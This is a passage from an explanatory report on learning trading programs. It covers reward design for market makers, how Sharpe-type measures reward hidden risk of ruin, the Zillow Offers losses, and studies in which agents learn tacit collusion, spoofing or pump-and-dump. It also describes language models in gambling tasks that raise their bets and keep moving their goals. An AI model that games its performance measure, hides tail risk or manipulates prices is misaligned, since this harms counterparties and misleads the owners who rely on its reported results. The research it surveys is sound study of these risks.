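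The second simulator changed two things at once, so it's unclear from the comparison how much of the drop came from adverse fills and how much from having fewer good ones. The 20% is also a rough choice. In Treasury futures it produced only 17% adverse fills, compared with 89% in the earlier count, and Lalor and Swishchuk acknowledge that it inflates the results there.

A program that learns its strategy by trial and error has the same difficulty. Lalor and Swishchuk (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Market-Making*, trained such a program over 1,000 simulated sessions. Its rewards were mostly positive without adverse fills and largely negative with them. In later tests, the program kept its inventory to about one unit in either direction, which reduced the extreme losses. A developer who trained and tested only in a simulator without adverse fills would have had no warning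 of these losses.

### Rewards that keep inventory small

The obvious reward for a learning market maker is the change in its total wealth after each step. Unlike a reward based on realised profit, this counts losses on positions the program still holds. But it can train the program to behave wrongly, because gains and losses on inventory may be far larger than the half-spreads the program earns.

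*Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (Spooner, Savani and colleagues, 2018) simulated market making in ten European shares, using order data from January to August 2010. The program traded 1,000 shares at a time and could hold up to 10,000. Trading 1,000 shares at half a spread from the mid-price earns it 500 times the spread. If the price moves by one spread while it holds 10,000 shares, it gains or loses 10,000 times the spread, which is 20 times as much. With profit as its only reward, the program held large positions and its results were unstable.

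The researchers then reduced the reward for lucky price moves:

reward = profit − max(0, η × inventory × price change).

With η set to 0.6, the program gets credit for only 40% of its gains on inventory but bears all of its losses. On HSBC shares, its average daily result improved from a loss of 12.5 to a gain of 13.9, in units of 10,000 market spreads, and the standard deviation fell from 155 to 11. Results on Santander shares also became steadier, with the standard deviation falling from 256 to 13, but the average gain fell from 39.6 to 5.8. A final version with other improvements still lost money on two of the ten shares.

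A more direct method is to subtract a penalty for holding inventory, but the right strength is hard to choose. *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis (Fernández Vicente, 2025), tested ten strengths in a simulated share market. With no penalty, the market maker held about as much value in shares as in cash, while with the strongest it held on average 59 times as much cash as shares. Profit fell as the penalty rose, and some market makers with strong penalties finished with less than their starting capital. They quoted prices that attracted few customers and paid to get rid of the little inventory they had.

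*Reinforcement Learning for Market Making in a Multi-agent Dealer Market* (Ganesh, Vadori and colleagues, 2019) tried three risk penalties on a learning program in a simulation built at JPMorgan. All three reduced the program's inventory and the swings in its value. The paper also includes one of the few tests with informed customers, who knew future price moves. The program offloaded much more of its inventory than a rule-based rival that didn't track how well informed its customers were, and it earned more. However, offloading was free in the simulation, while in a real market the program would have to pay someone else the half-spread.

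Spooner and Savani trained their market maker against an adversary instead of adding a penalty. The adversary was a second program that controlled the price trend and the flow of orders within set limits, and it earned whatever the market maker lost. It learned to push the price down when the market maker's inventory was positive and up when it was negative. Informed traders have a similar effect, since they sell to the market maker before a fall and buy from it before a rise. The table compares the results in a market with no adversary.

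| Simulated training | Average final wealth | Standard deviation of wealth | Wealth divided by its standard deviation | Standard deviation of final inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only, fixed market | 67.0 | 12.0 | 5.57 | 7.55 |
| Inventory penalty, fixed market | 63.4 | 6.8 | 9.36 | 1.45 |
| Profit only, against an adversary | 65.1 | 6.7 | 9.78 | 1.94 |

The ratios cover a single simulated session, so they are not comparable with annual Sharpe ratios. Training against the adversary made results about as steady as the inventory penalty did and reduced profit slightly less. The benefit depended on the adversary controlling the price trend. When it could change only how often orders arrived or how quickly they became scarce, the market maker's results were no steadier than with ordinary training.

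Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm. Training against an adversary raised the ratio from 5.9 to 16.5, although average wealth fell from 66.8 to 57.7. Training in randomly varying markets without an adversary raised the ratio to 14.8, whereas random variation had barely helped in Spooner and Savani's experiment. The advantage of an adversary over random variation therefore seems to depend on the learning algorithm.

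Wang and colleagues also let the market maker withdraw one or both of its quotes. It still quoted both prices more than 95% of the time, and its results hardly changed. It had little reason to withdraw in the simulation, because each trade was for a single unit and none of the customers was an informed trader.

### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, effectively acted as a market maker in houses from 2018 to 2021. Its Zillow Offers business bought homes for cash, made light repairs and resold them. Computer forecasts of resale prices guided its offers. It operated in about 25 metropolitan areas and focused on ordinary, mid-priced houses, which are easier for a computer to value than unusual ones.

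Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 in the third quarter of 2021, according to its results. It ended September with 9,790 homes and wrote down their value by $304 million, about $31,000 a home, because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for. In November it said it would close its home-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. That segment lost $881 million that year.

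Adverse selection is a plausible cause. An owner knows about a damp basement or noisy neighbours that the company's forecast may not reflect. Even owners with no such knowledge can compare an offer with rival bids. Suppose half of a company's offers are $15,000 too high and half are $15,000 too low. If every owner with a high offer accepts but only a third of those with a low offer do, the company overpays by an average of $7,500 on the homes it buys, even though its forecasts were right on average across all the homes it valued.

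Adverse selection only pushes a buyer towards paying too much, but Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, said that the company's forecasts had missed in both directions, and earlier in 2021 Zillow had earned more per home than it expected. Errors in forecasting the overall market fit this pattern better. American house prices were still rising in the autumn of 2021, but more slowly than in the spring, so a forecast that assumed the spring's growth would continue would have been too high for most homes, whatever their owners knew.

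The slowdown can't be the whole explanation either. Opendoor, a larger company in the same business, bought about 15,000 homes in the same quarter and reported a gross profit of about $200 million. Zillow's managers wanted to grow quickly, and shareholders who later sued alleged that the company had raised the algorithm's offers so that it could buy more homes. Zillow also had a backlog of renovations, which it gave as its reason for pausing new purchases in October. The longer a home waits for repairs, the further ahead the company has to forecast its resale price.

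Most of the write-down probably came from Zillow overestimating price growth and pushing to buy more homes, and adverse selection made it larger. To measure each part, an analyst would need Zillow's forecast and resale price for every home, and the offers that owners refused. Zillow learned of its errors slowly. A market maker in shares can compute a mark-out within a minute of a trade, but Zillow had to wait until it resold a home, and in the quarter of the write-down it bought more than three homes for each one it sold.

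## How performance measures reward hidden risk of ruin

Suppose a trade gains $1 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses $150 in the other one. On average it loses 51 cents. But a run of 50 such trades has a 60% chance of containing no losses, in which case the win rate is 100%. Because the gains are all the same size, the standard deviation is zero and the Sharpe ratio is infinite. A learning program whose training data happens to contain only the gains will learn to make this trade as often, and in as large a size, as it can.

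### Copying a skilled manager's returns

Hedge funds have long had this problem. They are private investment funds that often show clients their returns but not their positions. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Foster and Young, 2007) proved that a manager with no skill can copy the returns of any skilled manager for years without knowing how the skilled manager earns them.

The method uses binary put options, which pay $1 if an index finishes below a set level and nothing otherwise. Suppose a fund has $100 and wants to beat the risk-free rate by 10% this year. It chooses a level at which each option costs 9.09 cents and sells 110 of them shortly before they expire. The sale brings in $10, so the fund holds $110, exactly what it would owe if the index finished below the level. In that case, the fund loses everything. Otherwise, it keeps the $110, puts the money in government bonds for the rest of the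 year and reports an excess return of 10%.

At a fair price, an option that costs 9.09 cents has about a 9.09% chance of paying out. The fund therefore survives the year with a probability of about 90.9%, which is 1/1.1. For an excess return of *a* a year,

chance of surviving *n* years ≥ 1/(1 + *a*)ⁿ.

A fund can report an excess return of 10% a year by repeatedly making a bet that has a 90.9% chance of turning $100 into $110 and otherwise loses everything. Its true excess return is zero, because the bet is worth $100 on average. The fund has a 62% chance of avoiding ruin for five years and a 39% chance of avoiding it for ten.

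The proof assumes that the index follows the standard random model of option pricing, that options trade at the model's prices and that trading them costs nothing. It also assumes that the index is expected to grow faster than the risk-free rate. Option prices then overstate the true chance of a fall, so the formula gives a minimum. With trading costs, the manager would have to take a somewhat higher risk of ruin to report the same return.

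Foster and Young point out that a manager who sells these bets in the sincere belief that he is beating the market produces the same record as a fraud. A program can also produce that record without any intent to deceive. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 worthless programs happen to trade this way. After five years, about 62 of them will have beaten the risk-free rate by 10% every year, and a developer who ranks all 1,000 by Sharpe ratio will find those 62 at the top.

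### Why performance contracts don't screen out the unskilled

Hedge funds commonly charge 2% of the fund each year plus 20% of the excess return. Foster and Young consider a $100 million fund and a risk-free rate of 5%. Over ten years, a manager who really adds 10% a year earns more than $80 million in fees, while a mimic earns more than $40 million on average.

Foster and Young then consider the usual remedies. A high-water mark allows a bonus only when the fund exceeds its previous peak, but a mimic's fund rises every year until it collapses. Making the manager own part of the fund doesn't help, because fairly priced options cost the owner nothing on average. Holding back the bonus for ten years works better than it appears from their figures. They put the mimic's expected bonus at $43 million, but that is the amount due if the fund survives. With a 39% chance of survival, the expected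 bonus is about $17 million, on top of the annual 2% fee.

A penalty for losses seems the most promising remedy. Suppose the manager must deposit an amount *D* and forfeits it if the fund collapses. Let *X* be the factor by which a skilled manager multiplies money relative to a safe investment, and let *F* be the fee. The mimic collects *F* with probability 1/*X* and loses *D* otherwise, so the job is worth taking if

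*F* > *D*(*X* − 1).

A skilled manager could turn down the job, invest the deposit independently and gain *D*(*X* − 1), so the job is worth taking only if *F* exceeds that amount. A penalty large enough to deter the mimics therefore also deters the skilled managers. This holds for managers who care only about average earnings. A smaller penalty would deter a more cautious mimic, although Foster and Young reply that such a manager could spread the risk over several funds.

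*Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010) concludes that no pay scheme based on returns alone can separate skilled managers from unskilled ones, and that taking back past bonuses fails unless investors can also see positions and strategies. *Rewarding trading skills without inducing gambling* (2015) reaches a more hopeful conclusion. In its model, taking hidden tail risk is also the best way to fake skill, but a long-term contract can deter this by moving the pay dates according to the manager's cumulative results.

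The argument about penalties doesn't apply to trading programs, because a program cannot turn down the job. Its designer can make the penalty for ruin as large as necessary. But the penalty affects what the program learns only if ruin occurs in training.

### Capital Decimation Partners

*Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (Lo, 2001) describes a hypothetical fund called Capital Decimation Partners and calculates its returns from actual market prices. On each monthly expiry date, the fund sells S&P 500 put options with strikes about 7% below the index and at most three months to expiry. It starts with $10 million, and the options exchange's collateral requirement determines how many options it can sell.

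| January 1992 to December 1999 | Capital Decimation Partners | S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average monthly return | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| Losing months out of 96 | 6 | 36 |
| Worst month | −18.3% | −8.9% |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | 1.94 | 0.98 |
| Final value of $1 invested | $27 | $3.70 |

The fund's rule involves no forecast. The fund made its first trade on December 20, 1991, when the index stood at 387. It sold 2,300 puts with a strike of 360 for $4.625 per unit of the index, and each put covered 100 units. Four weeks later the index had risen to 419, the puts were worth $1.125 per unit, and the fund had gained $805,000, or 8%.

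Those 2,300 puts could have cost the fund up to $82.8 million, the amount due if the index went to zero. A 20% fall by the expiry date would have used up the whole $10 million. In October 1987 the index had fallen by more than that in one day, but it did not do so again in the eight years that Lo simulated.

The fund's losses in August and September 1998, around the time of Russia's debt default, were a warning. It lost 32% while the index lost 14%. The fund then gained 27% in October and 23% in November, and finished the year up 87%. An investor could easily have taken this recovery as evidence that the strategy was robust.

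### The portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio

Selling insurance against crashes is close to the best way to raise a Sharpe ratio without skill. Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2002), in *Sharpening Sharpe Ratios*, worked out which portfolio has the highest ratio when a manager cannot forecast anything but can trade options freely. Its excess return in a given outcome is

*x* = *m* + *g*(1 − *q*/*p*),

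where *m* is the average excess return, *g* is a positive constant, *p* is the true probability of the outcome and *q* is the probability implied by option prices. Because investors pay extra for protection against crashes, *q*/*p* is highest when the market crashes, so that is when this portfolio does worst.

In one example, an index with a volatility of 15% has a Sharpe ratio of 0.63. For every unit of the index it holds, a fund sells 2.58 puts with strikes 12% below today's price and 0.77 calls (rights to buy) with strikes 12% above it. This raises the fund's ratio to 0.74, but a 37% fall in the index over the year would wipe it out. Under the model used in the example, the chance of such a year is below one in 20,000, yet American shares lost about that much in 2008.

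Selling calls can improve the Sharpe ratio because it gives up unusually large gains, which the ratio counts as risk. Goetzmann and colleagues illustrate this treatment of gains with imaginary analysts who always know which half of the companies in an industry will do better over the next year. A fund that followed these analysts in every industry would never have had a losing year between 1981 and 1999, but its Sharpe ratio would have been only 4.26.

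If the average excess return has been negative so far, a manager who wants the highest ratio for the whole period should borrow heavily and take much larger positions, which is also dangerous. The same strategy is best for a program that has this objective and whose inputs include its past returns.

Goetzmann and colleagues connect their result to Integral Investment Management, a Dallas hedge fund that boasted of the industry's highest Sharpe ratio in 1998. They cite a Wall Street Journal report that the fund's manager spoke of making 1% to 2% a month unless the underlying shares fell by more than 30%. The fund appears to have sold puts on American share indices. The Art Institute of Chicago lost nearly $43 million in the fund.

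### A measure that is harder to manipulate

Goetzmann, Ingersoll, Spiegel and Welch later proposed a replacement in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures* (2007). They found that managers can manipulate the popular measures substantially even when trading is expensive. As Rácz (2019), in *Comparison of Manipulation-proof Measures on Hungarian Data*, explains, the replacement had to give every fund a single score that doesn't depend on the fund's size, fit standard theory about market prices and offer uninformed managers no expected gain from departing from the benchmark. The formula is

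Θ = 1/[(1 − ρ)Δ*t*] × ln{(1/*T*) Σ [(1 + *r*ₜ)/(1 + *f*ₜ)]^(1 − ρ)}.

Here *r*ₜ is the fund's return in period *t*, *f*ₜ is the risk-free return, *T* is the number of periods and Δ*t* is the length of each in years. ρ is the investor's risk aversion, usually set between 2 and 4. The score Θ is the steady annual return above the risk-free rate that this investor would value as highly as the fund's actual returns.

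When ρ is 3, the formula raises each period's growth to the power −2. A month that beats the risk-free rate by 10% adds 0.83 to the sum, and a month that trails it by 60% adds 6.25. A larger sum lowers the score, and a total loss in any month makes the score minus infinity.

Lo's monthly figures show that this measure can fail to reveal a hidden risk of ruin before a large loss, but that it then falls much further than the Sharpe ratio. With ρ at 3 and a risk-free rate of 0.4% a month, Capital Decimation Partners scores about 33% a year and the S&P 500 about 10%. If the fund then loses 60% in a 97th month, its score drops to about −1%, below that of government bills. Its Sharpe ratio drops only to about 1.1, still above the index's 0.98 for the original eight years.

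The measure thus penalises a crash much more than the Sharpe ratio does, but only once the crash is in the data. Its guarantee applies to the average score over all possible histories, and an investor sees only one. Choosing ρ also requires judgement, and a different value can change the ranking of two funds.

Rácz also describes a "doubt ratio", which another group of researchers derived from the measure to detect returns that look too good for their risk. It is roughly twice the average excess return divided by the variance, plus 1. Values above 150 counted as suspicious, and 34 of 1,710 hedge funds exceeded 150 at the 5% significance level. Other statistical tests flagged 80% of those 34. Capital Decimation Partners would have scored only about 21, because its returns varied a good deal from month to month.

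*A Markov Test for Alpha* (Foster, Stine and Young, 2011) presents a test of fund performance that allows for crashes that haven't happened yet. Its example is a "Piggyback Fund" that holds the S&P 500 and adds 2% every six months by selling options that would bankrupt it if the buyers exercised them. A standard significance test gives this worthless fund a *t*-statistic of 17, where about 2 usually counts as significant. To pass the paper's test at the 5% level, a fund must grow twentyfold after adjustment for the market and the risk-free rate, because a fund without skill has at most a 1 in 20 chance of doing so. The Piggyback Fund fails, but a manager who truly adds 10% a year would need about 31 years to pass. Foster and colleagues shorten the wait by applying the test to a version of the fund that invests with borrowed money.

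### What trained programs do in experiments

Developers train programs on these measures. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduced a way to train programs on the exact Sharpe ratio instead of the approximation used earlier. Its agents, which traded 11 sector indices of the S&P 500, achieved higher Sharpe ratios in the training years than agents trained on the approximation, but overfitting remained a problem.

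Other designers mix several measures. The reward in *A Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning Reward for Financial Trading* (2025) adds up the annual return, the return divided by beta (sensitivity to the market) and a bonus for beating a benchmark, then subtracts a penalty for downside volatility. This penalty would discourage trades that often lose a little, but a program that sold puts during a calm training period would have almost no downside volatility and therefore almost no penalty.

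The closest evidence of hidden risk-taking comes from deep hedging, in which a program learns to offset the risk of options that a bank has sold. *Deep Hedging* (2021) proves that, under certain assumptions, a hedge learned from real-world probabilities is the sum of a true hedge and a second set of trades that only seek profit. *Is the difference between deep hedging and delta hedging a statistical arbitrage?* (2024) looked for such trades in simulated markets. When the objective penalised losses too little relative to gains, the program added speculative trades that exploited what its risk measure failed to capture. The speculation disappeared when the objective was conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, with a strict enough cut-off. *Deep Hedging with Options Using the Implied Volatility Surface* (2025) ran a similar check on its own programs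 and found no speculation, so the problem depends on the objective and doesn't affect all learned hedges.

Even with a good objective, a program still needs training data that include crashes. In *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained programs to hedge a changing collection of customers' options by trading the index, with the objective of minimizing the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. They trained one program on S&P 500 history from 1996 to 2017, including the 2008 crisis, and another in a simulator with constant volatility and no crashes. They tested both on data from 2018 to 2023 against delta hedging, the textbook method of cancelling out the effect of small price moves.

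The program trained on real history reduced the average loss in the worst cases by 3.1%, and by 8.9% in volatile, falling markets. The one trained in the simulator had the same objective but did not beat delta hedging, the textbook method. The program trained on history had learned to favour positions that gain when the market falls, and in rising markets its worst losses were 7% to 10% larger than with delta hedging. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the 3.1% is an average over five training runs that all used the same six years of prices.

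Language models can take excessive risks without any training on a trading reward. Lee, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, found that models in gambling tasks took more risk when they could choose the size of their bets and when they were asked to set their own profit goals. Goal-setting roughly doubled the rate of bankruptcy, a stronger effect than an instruction to maximise reward, and the models kept moving their targets. This matters for anyone who gives an LLM trading agent a monthly profit target. However, the models went bankrupt by openly betting too much, not by building a smooth record on a hidden risk.

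There is therefore little direct evidence that trading programs learn to hide tail risk. None of these experiments trained a program on the Sharpe ratio, let it sell options in a calm market and then exposed it to a crash. The mathematics shows that such a program would have a strong incentive to sell insurance, and the hedging experiments show that programs can exploit a weak risk measure. How often programs that trade real money learn to hide tail risk is unknown.

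### Can positions and stress tests reveal the risk?

An owner who can see a program's positions doesn't have to rely on its returns to judge its risk. Anyone who saw the 2,300 puts that Capital Decimation Partners had sold could calculate, with a simple stress test, that a 20% fall would ruin it. Foster and Young also recommend that skilled managers set themselves apart by being transparent about their strategies and risks.

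But Lo shows that positions alone can mislead. His second invented fund, Capital Decimation Partners II, trades 500 securities and holds no options. It buys more of a stock as the price falls and sells as it rises, in amounts that reproduce the gains and losses of a sold put. In one week, one stock falls from $40.25 to $36.50 and the fund raises its holding from 5,850 shares to 33,013. A stress test at the start of that week, which assumes that the price falls to $25 and the position doesn't change, shows a loss of about $89,000. With that week's purchases included, the same fall loses the fund about $400,000, even if it buys nothing more as the price drops from $36.50 to $25.

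Measured correlations can also hide the risk of combining positions. Lo considers two funds that are unrelated in normal times but share a rare shock, which occurs in one period out of 1,000 and has ten times the variance of each fund's own fluctuations. Their measured correlation over all periods is below 1%, but during the shock it is about 91%. A stress test that uses the measured correlation will show gains in one fund offsetting losses in the other when both would actually be collapsing.

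Standard risk reports have similar gaps. Value-at-risk, a common measure, estimates a loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, for example in 5% of periods. Lo calculates that it would take 475 years of data to estimate the probability of an event with a 5% chance of happening each year, from its frequency alone, to within a standard error of one percentage point. *Form PF and Hedge Funds* (2016), from the US Office of Financial Research, tested the form hedge funds use to report their risks to American regulators. It simulated many funds that held shares and sold options, all constructed so that their forms looked identical.

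Loss limits help when prices move gradually. A rule that closes all positions after a 10% loss would have taken effect at Capital Decimation Partners in August 1998. It cannot protect a fund that sells binary options, which may go from a full gain to a total loss within a day, or a fund whose market opens 20% lower. A limit on the largest possible loss, checked before each order, doesn't depend on selling in time. It would have blocked the first sale of puts, which could have cost $82.8 million, and would also block an options agent's order that leaves out a protective put.

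The owner of a trading program can also run it through a simulated crash and let it keep trading as prices fall, which an outside investor in a hedge fund usually cannot do. For Capital Decimation Partners II, this test would show purchases growing as prices fall, which a fixed list of positions doesn't show. One run per scenario is enough for a rule-based program, but an LLM agent may trade differently each time it sees the same prices, so its owner needs to run each crash many times to find the rare runs in which it keeps buying.

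## How algorithms learn to manipulate prices or collude

A program trained only to maximise profit can harm the traders it trades with. It gets the same reward for a cent a share gained by forecasting the price well as for one gained by tricking somebody into selling too cheaply, so training favours whichever method makes more money.

Counterparties lose money to manipulation first, but the operator may lose money later because regulators fine manipulators. In 2011 Michael Coscia, an American futures trader, used programs that placed large orders and cancelled them within a fraction of a second. He made about $1.4 million in ten weeks. American and British regulators made him and his firm pay about $3.7 million, and an American court sentenced him to three years in prison.

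Coscia told his programs what to do, but a learning program may learn to do something similar without being told to. Its reward is unlikely to include a fine that comes years after the trades, so the reward is a badly chosen objective if the operator wants only lawful profits.

### A market with two informed traders

Programs can also profit by competing less with each other. Suppose two traders know that an asset priced at $100 will pay $112 at the end of the day. Every 1,000 shares they buy raises the price by $1, and all the shares trade at the resulting price. If the two compete, each does best to buy 4,000 shares. The price rises to $108 and each earns $16,000. If both buy only 3,000, the price rises to $106 and each earns $18,000, while the people who sold to them lose $36,000 instead of $32,000. This restraint is hard to sustain, because if one trader buys 4,000 shares while the other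 still buys 3,000, the first earns $20,000 and the other $15,000.

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether learning programs would discover such restraint. In their simulated market, a new asset trades each period and pays out at the end. Two programs know the payout in advance. Noise traders buy and sell at random. Another group of investors ignores news, buying when the price is below its long-run average and selling when it is above. A market maker sets the price using the total order flow and records of the last 10,000 periods.

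The two programs use Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each keeps a table of 46,500 estimates, one for every combination of the previous price, the previous payout, the current payout and 15 possible order sizes. An estimate predicts the total profit, now and later, from placing that order in that situation. After each trade, the program updates one entry:

new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation).

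At first the programs choose many orders at random. Over time, each program makes fewer random choices and more often picks the order with the highest estimate. The programs cannot communicate, and neither has information about how the other works.

Dou and colleagues measured the outcome with an index:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit).

The measure of collusion is 0 under full competition and 1 for a perfect cartel. With little random trading, it averaged about 0.75 over 1,000 runs, and profits were about 10% above the competitive level. Even a perfect cartel of two would earn only about 12.5% more than two competitors, as in the example where the cartel earns $18,000 and the competitors earn $16,000.

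Each program earned about 54 per period in the model's units, and the investors who ignore news lost about 108. The noise traders and the market maker roughly broke even. Collusion raised the programs' profit by 10%, which implies that the investors who ignore news would have lost about 98 without it. Collusion therefore caused only about a tenth of their loss, and the rest came from trading against better-informed programs.

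### Punishment read from prices

When there is little random trading, the previous price shows whether the other program placed a small order. A moderate price move means that both did, and a large one means that at least one didn't. The programs learned to place small orders after moderate moves and large orders after large ones. A program that breaks the pattern by placing a large order therefore competes against larger orders in the next period.

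The programs learn this without reasoning about a rival. While both still choose mostly at random, they estimate that large orders earn the most. Once both regularly place large orders, prices move closer to the payout, profits shrink and the estimates for large orders fall. The programs still choose at random occasionally, and so find that small orders earn more after a moderate price move. As both switch to small orders, moderate moves become more common, which reinforces the behaviour. After a large move, a large order remains the best choice.

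To check this explanation, Dou and colleagues added an unexpected noise order that moved the price against the trained programs. An order of 0.25% of a program's usual order size had no effect on later trading. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% made the programs trade more aggressively in the next period, by similar amounts, and slightly more aggressively in the period after that. The researchers also forced one program to place a larger order for a single period. That program gained and the other lost, but in the next period both traded aggressively and lost.

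The most convincing test removed the previous price from the programs' tables. The collusion index fell to zero, so in this market the programs' restraint depended on that information.

### Shared overcaution in noisy markets

When random trading is heavy, a program can infer little from the price about what the other program did. An error in how the programs learned still raised profits above the competitive level.

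Suppose a program places a large buy order just as the noise traders are buying too. The price jumps, the program loses heavily, and its estimate of the profit from large orders drops. It then stops placing them, so it gets no new results that could correct the estimate. If the noise traders happen to sell instead, the program makes a large profit and its estimate rises too far, but it keeps placing large orders and ordinary results bring the estimate back down. Only the errors caused by bad luck last, so programs that learn this way end up trading too cautiously.

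Each program again earned about 54, but this time the investors who ignore news lost 88 and the noise traders lost 20. When the researchers forced one program to place a larger order, it gained and the other did not respond. Either program could therefore have earned more by trading more, without being punished. Their restraint comes from estimation error, and it is profitable only because both programs make the same mistake. A competitor with a better learning method could exploit it, so this kind of restraint may be less stable in a real market than in the simulation.

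The two mechanisms also need different remedies. Dou and colleagues warn that limiting the programs' memory or complexity could prevent punishment but make overcaution worse.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) objects to calling any of this collusion. He argues that collusion means a secret agreement, and that Dou and colleagues themselves deny any agreement or intent. His objection to the word is reasonable, particularly for overcaution, which Dou and colleagues accept may not count as collusion under an earlier definition. But the sellers in the example still get $106 for an asset worth $112, whether or not anyone agreed on the price.

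### Learned spoofing

Spoofing means placing orders that one intends to cancel, to mislead other traders. A 2010 American law bans it explicitly. Suppose sellers are offering 500 shares at the lowest asking price and buyers want 500 at the highest bid. A trader who wants to buy cheaply adds an offer to sell 1,500 shares. Other traders see four times as many shares for sale as buyers want, expect the price to fall and hurry to sell. The trader buys from them at the bid and cancels the large offer.

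*Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas, 2023) used Nasdaq data from April 2023 to measure how trading varies with the imbalance between buy and sell orders in the order book. For Apple shares, orders to sell immediately arrived 0.18 times a second when the book was balanced and 0.61 times a second when sell orders dominated. The orders were smaller in the second case, but the volume sold still roughly doubled, from about 18 to 39 shares a second.

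Cartea and colleagues then worked out the best strategy for a market maker that observes only its inventory and the balance of the order book. The market maker earns money from trades and is penalized for holding inventory. It can choose among ordinary orders of different sizes, with no separate action for spoofing. Even so, the best strategy sometimes places a large order on one side of the book and then an order on the other side, which together amount to spoofing, so any learning program that finds the best strategy will learn to spoof.

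The market maker learns to spoof only under certain conditions. A large order must be able to shift the balance of the book, and the gap between the buying and selling prices must be wide enough to make the trade worthwhile. The market maker must also be fairly willing to hold inventory, because somebody may accept the large order before the market maker cancels it. Spoofing was optimal for some range of inventory penalties in every Nasdaq share that Cartea and colleagues examined. A stronger inventory penalty makes results steadier, and in this case it also makes spoofing less likely.

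Sometimes the market maker benefits if a trader accepts the large order, because it can then quickly reverse the trade at a profit. Such an order is harder to prosecute under a law that requires an intent to cancel.

The evidence has two gaps. First, a fake imbalance may produce a weaker reaction than the Nasdaq figures suggest, because a real one may reflect real news. Cartea and colleagues show that their conditions still hold if a spoof order shifts the book only some of the time, as long as it has a meaningful effect. Second, the derivation doesn't show whether a program would find the best strategy, or how long that would take.

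*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) describes a trading program that learned to manipulate prices. Byrd first put a hand-written spoofer in a simulated share market with many other traders and trained a second program to recognise its spoofing. He then replaced the spoofer with a profit-maximising learning agent, which discovered spoofing by itself. Finally, he used the second program's judgements to adjust the agent's reward. The agent stopped spoofing and remained profitable, though it earned less than it could have by spoofing.

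### Pump-and-dump in 500 practice rounds

A pump-and-dump trader drives a price up by buying, then sells at the higher price. This normally fails because the selling drives the price back down. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) simulates a market in which the scheme can work, because the lasting effect of a trade on the price grows very slowly with the trade's size. A trade 20 times as large moves the price only 1.35 times as far. Twenty small purchases therefore raise the price much more than one sale of the same total size lowers it.

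In 500 practice rounds of 21 trades each, a trading agent learned to buy in the first 20 trades and sell everything in the last. At medium volatility, it made money in later tests and beat a conventional program that used the correct form of the market model but had to estimate its parameters.

Part of this pattern came from the set-up, which required the agent to finish each round with no shares and used a reward formula that credited it for buying. When Tsaknaki and colleagues reversed a sign in the formula, the agent sold first instead. The profit also depended on a calm market. When volatility was set to match that of Microsoft's shares in April 2018, no method made a statistically significant profit, not even one that knew the true parameters. The agent had succeeded at less than a fifth of that volatility.

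### SEBI's case against Jane Street

The largest current dispute over alleged manipulation by an algorithmic trading firm is in India. On July 3, 2025, the country's market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), barred the American firm Jane Street from Indian markets and ordered the seizure of 48.4 billion rupees ($567 million) in allegedly unlawful gains.

SEBI's main example is January 17, 2024, when options on Bank Nifty, an index of Indian bank shares, were about to expire. According to its order, Jane Street spent 43.7 billion rupees ($526 million) that morning on bank shares and futures, which pushed the index up. At the same time, it built an options position, equivalent to about 321 billion rupees ($3.9 billion) of the index, that would gain if the index fell. It then sold the shares and futures, and the index dropped. The firm lost about $7 million on the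 shares and futures but gained about $88 million on the options. If SEBI is right, whoever took the other side of those options traded at prices Jane Street had distorted.

Jane Street denies manipulation and has described its trading as basic index arbitrage. It says the options and the bank shares implied different levels for the index, so it bought whichever was cheaper and sold the other. Arbitrage can explain why it bought the shares and bet against the index at the same time. It is a weaker explanation for why the options position was more than seven times as large as the share purchases, since an arbitrageur would normally keep the two sides about equal. But a firm may also lawfully bet that an index will fall, so the size of the position doesn't settle whether Jane Street bought the shares to move the index.

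Jane Street deposited the disputed sum in July 2025, and SEBI lifted the ban that month. The firm then complained to India's Securities Appellate Tribunal that SEBI was withholding documents the firm needed for its defence. In September 2026 it told the tribunal that reviews by SEBI and the National Stock Exchange had found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*, 2026). SEBI replied that the firm had enough material and should explain its trades (Business Standard, *Jane Street should explain trading strategies, Sebi tells SAT in hearing*, 2026). On December 9, the tribunal ordered SEBI to hand over some of the additional documents (Business Today, *Jane Street gets partial relief as SAT directs SEBI to share additional documents*, 2026). The tribunal has not ruled on whether Jane Street manipulated the market.

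SEBI accuses a firm of choosing a manipulative strategy in this case. It has not alleged that a learning program devised the trades without instruction, so the case is no evidence that an AI system had goals of its own. This kind of scheme also doesn't require a large algorithmic trading firm. In September 2026, SEBI acted against two related Indian companies for allegedly using futures trades to distort the prices of less-traded shares and profit on options, according to The New Indian Express's *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026).

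### Simple markets, long training and few competitors

The simulations of collusion leave out much of what makes real trading difficult. In the simulations by Dou and colleagues, the programs are given the exact payoff of each asset, and the kind of market they trade in never changes. Real firms disagree about values and regularly replace their models, which could disrupt a learned pattern before it becomes stable.

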